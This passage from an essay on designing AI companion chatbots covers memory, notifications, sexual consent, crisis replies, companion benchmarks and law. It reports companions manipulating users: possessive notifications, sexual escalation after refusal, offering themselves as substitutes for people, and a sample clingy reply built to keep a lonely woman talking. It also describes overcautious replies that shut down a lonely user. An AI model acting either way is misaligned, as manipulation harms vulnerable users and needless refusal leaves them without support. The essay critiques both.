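But memory may matter less than tone. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some people a chatbot that could draw on earlier conversations. These people rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without it. Yet memory had little or no effect on most outcomes. It moved people's view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points, while a warm style moved it by 14. Warm versions seemed more personalised even without memory.

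Switching off memory for children by default, as California does, may therefore do less to prevent attachment than the state's rules on what the bot says. But the trial lasted only four weeks, and memory could matter more after two years.

Memory also helps a companion respond safely to someone who has mentioned self-harm before. The safer design lets users see, correct and delete what the app has stored, keeps safety-related information for a limited time, and never uses what users have confided to make them stay.

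### Unprompted messages

A companion that messages its user unprompted can interrupt the user's time with other people. When one participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* visited her boyfriend's city, her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with a person instead of with it.

Bots can do something similar within a conversation. Participants' companions ended nearly every message with a question, even after the user had said she felt better. Such questions prompt the user to reply even when the conversation has reached a natural end.

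No trial seems to have isolated the effect of either habit, so the case for restraint rests on these accounts and on how little a user would lose by it. Notifications should be off until she turns them on, and should be about things she asked for, such as a reminder about Thursday's interview. They shouldn't mention how long she has been away. In a chat, the bot should ask a question when the answer would help her, and otherwise let the conversation end.

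### Sexual content

Sexual escalation can deepen a relationship faster than the user wants. One participant said her companion turned every topic sexual. When she objected, it told her that sexuality was part of its nature. Another told hers to stop, and it apologised but then started again. But a third had picked his app because it could make explicit images, so these accounts don't support removing sexual content for adults.

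Companion models should require consent for sexual content. For adults, such content should be off until they turn it on, in a setting separate from the one for romance. The bot shouldn't be the one to escalate, and when the user says stop, it should stop and remember the request. A developer can test this by having a simulated user refuse once and counting how often the bot raises the subject again over the next hundred messages. Minors shouldn't get sexual content at all.

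### Crisis

A companion can fail a suicidal user by going along with what he says or by shutting the conversation down. Developers have legal reasons to avoid going along with him, but shutting the conversation down can look like caution. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) quotes someone who had shown strong emotion to an AI and been rejected: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". One quotation can't show how common this is, but someone who confides in a chatbot may have nobody else to talk to.

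The safer reply keeps the same voice, asks directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, gives a helpline number, and helps them reach a person. It also drops any role-play and withholds information that could be used for self-harm, but continues the conversation. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about suicide, which may reassure some developers who fear that a direct question plants the idea. Researchers and clinicians asked the questions in those studies, so companies should still check how users respond when a bot asks.

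### Other people, and shame

When one participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* worried about staying single, her AI companion told her that she would meet people, "and you have me". After that, she began to see it as a person. The bot was offering itself as a substitute just when she was thinking about meeting someone, although the remark sounds kind.

Bots rarely criticise a user's friends and family outright. In *INTIMA*'s 2025 results, the rarest attachment-building behaviour was claiming to be better than human company. The researchers were more worried that models set fewer boundaries as users became more vulnerable, even though the same models readily explained their limits to a user who said the AI was "growing".

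Encouragement to contact other people works best when it is specific and occasional. A woman whose illness keeps her at home can't act on "try getting out more", but she might manage a ten-minute call with a former colleague. Someone who gets the same suggestion every night will learn to ignore it.

The companion also shouldn't make her feel foolish for talking to it. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. They found deep attachment among people who denied that their chatbot had real human qualities and who struggled to reconcile the relationship with social norms. A lecture on what a language model is would tell such users little and might add to the shame that makes people hide their use.

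### What the newer tests show

*INTIMA* judges one reply to one prompt, but Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Small Talk* why that isn't enough. They gave models the same personal message after different conversations and found that the earlier conversation affected the reply, particularly whether the model accepted or questioned the user's view. After a user had confided something painful, the effect usually lasted for several turns of small talk. They also compared eight models with human supporters and found that, on several behaviours, the models differed from the humans most consistently when people pulled back after opening up. Testers should therefore look closely at what a companion does when its user starts to withdraw.

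*CompanionBench* tests models in 20-turn conversations. Each of its 500 simulated users withholds some things until the model earns their trust, and becomes guarded again if the model lectures or rushes them. Every model did fairly well on boundaries and safety, scoring at least 7.6 out of 10. The most common failing was sounding warm without helping, for instance by offering empty encouragement. The three models tuned for role-play ranked near the bottom.

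GPT-4o, whose retirement upset many users, came second to last on the test in both English and Chinese. Those users may have valued something the test doesn't measure, such as playfulness. The test also has no human baseline and uses other models as judges. Still, the result is a reason not to treat users' devotion to a model as proof that it supports them well.

Two newer tests deal more directly with dependence. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a test that scores ten models separately for adult and teenage users. It checks for pet names, promises to always be there and encouragement to keep secrets from parents, among other things. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a simulated user starts by deferring to the chatbot on minor matters, then asks it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable, and finally says she finds it hard to decide anything without it. This progression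 is closer to how dependence might develop, but a good score would not prove that real users are better off.

### Where only norms restrain the developer

If no law applies, critics can only act on what they can see, so the developer should publish standards that an outsider can check. For example, an outsider can check the rule "After a goodbye, the companion asks no question and makes no new offer," and one conversation that broke it would embarrass the company. A promise to "support healthy relationships" is too vague to check.

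Outside testers need access to months-old accounts as well as new ones. They should choose their own prompts and publish without the company's approval. The company also shouldn't use its own model as the only judge, because the judge models in *CompanionBench* favoured models from their own maker by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Measures of user welfare matter most because they affect what the developer builds next. Suppose a team compares two replies to a goodbye and picks the one after which users stay longer. Given results like those of De Freitas and colleagues, where users stayed 98 seconds after a hint at a secret and 16 seconds after a plain farewell, the team would choose the hint. If it counted time after a goodbye against a reply, the same data would lead it to choose the plain farewell.

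A company could also ask users every few months whether they sleep well, spend time with other people and feel glad about their time in the app. It would learn more from the answers if it randomly gave some users a less clingy version of the companion. It should publish the results for heavy and light users separately.

### Where the law applies

A statute gives developers a reason to act but does not always make clear what to build. They have to turn its terms into behaviour they can test.

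| Legal term | A possible test | What should still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Submit a strong and a weak version of the same essay and see whether the praise changes | Honest praise for something specific |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | Have a simulated user hand over more and more decisions, then ask whether this is wise | Comfort and advice that leave the decision to the user |
| Claiming human emotions | Ask late in a long conversation whether the bot missed the user | Sympathy, such as "that sounds hard" |
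| Discouraging breaks | Say goodbye from new and old accounts, at different hours | A safety question to someone in danger |

Dependence is the hardest term to test because it describes the user rather than the bot. Nguyen and colleagues define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens a person's control over their decisions. Open models that a company could run on its own machines satisfactorily detected 12 of the 14 signs of overreliance they list in at least one set-up. Only about 10% of users' messages contained any sign, so a detector has to monitor many conversations to find patterns. Testing the bot's responses to simulated users avoids that intrusion. Legal duties should concentrate on those responses because the company controls them.

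A company can satisfy the text of a law and still hurt people. The easiest crisis reply to defend in court is a fixed paragraph with a helpline number, because the company can prove that it appeared. But the user may feel shut out by it. Developers should therefore also measure what distressed users do next, such as whether they reply, contact the helpline or close the app.

Regulators could reduce the legal risk of kinder replies. New York's new law bars chatbots from making emotional appeals to minors, and a cautious lawyer might think this covers "please tell your mum tonight". The attorney general could clarify that it doesn't.

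### One message and three replies

Suppose the 58-year-old woman writes to her companion late one evening: "I don't really have anyone else. You're all I have."

A model designed to keep her talking might reply, "You're all I have too. Nobody gets you the way I do. Stay a bit longer? There's something I've been wanting to tell you." She might well enjoy reading this, but it claims a need the bot doesn't have, places the bot above everyone she knows, and ends with the hook that worked best in the experiment.

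When a user admits to being lonely, a model whose developer mainly fears a lawsuit might reply, "I am an AI and cannot form relationships. If you are in distress, please contact a licensed professional or a crisis line. I am unable to discuss this further." An auditor might accept everything this reply says about the AI. But the user already knows that she is talking to an AI, and she hasn't said she is in danger. The model has ended the conversation because she said she was lonely.

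A careful reply might be: "That sounds very lonely, especially after a week stuck indoors. I can keep talking with you, but I'm an AI, and I can't drop by or notice if you're ill. You mentioned Ruth from your old job. Would a short call with her feel possible, or is that too much right now? Is tonight like most nights, or does it feel worse?"

This reply mentions being an AI because that explains what she is missing. It names one person and one small step, and makes it easy for her to say no. The last question gives her a chance to say if she is in danger, but doesn't treat loneliness as an emergency. If her answer sounds hopeless, the model should ask directly about suicide. If she says she's tired and going to bed, it should say good night.

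The careful reply also has a weakness. It asks two questions, and a bot that did this every evening would be coaxing her. If Ruth has stopped returning her calls, the model should drop the suggestion and not bring it up again.

### What should vary with age or the law

Some design choices should be the same for every user in every country. A companion model has no good reason to plead with, threaten or shame anyone, and a suicidal person needs a humane reply whether or not the law requires one.

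For minors, romance, sexual content and notifications should be off by default. The bot should suggest talking to a parent or another trusted adult sooner than it would suggest a friend to an adult user, though some teenagers aren't safe at home.

The law determines the notices, age checks and records a company needs, and it sometimes rules out the better design. The careful reply to the 15-year-old boy mentions Ruth, a friend he had named in an earlier session. If he wrote the same message in New York after 1 January, the bot probably couldn't mention her and would have to ask him again whom he could talk to. Asking again is clumsy but workable, and much better than refusing to discuss the subject.

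### The objection that this is paternalistic

An adult might reply that nobody asked the developer to look after her. She may want a jealous companion that begs her to stay, as other people want sad films. She may also dislike having a company in another country decide how much she should see her friends and build that opinion into every conversation.

No neutral design exists, because the bot has to say something when a user leaves, and someone has already influenced what that will be. A plain goodbye takes no option away from the user, who can keep talking for as long as they like. In the experiment on farewells, most of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go, so it is hard to argue that the manipulative replies gave them what they wanted.

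Knox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agency. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit serves his desire to smoke now but not his desire to stop. This distinction is useful but risky, because a company could use it to overrule almost any choice by claiming to know what the user really wants. The remedy is to ask the user, who could decide one afternoon that the companion should wind down conversations at eleven and change her mind the next day.

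The objection is stronger for warmth. If every bot were colder, many users would enjoy them less, and coldness can hurt too. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 16% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the other versions. Developers should therefore let adults choose the tone, and even a possessive character if they ask for one. Users should also be able to turn off suggestions about seeing friends, except in a crisis. But even a possessive character should not pressure users to stay when they say good night.
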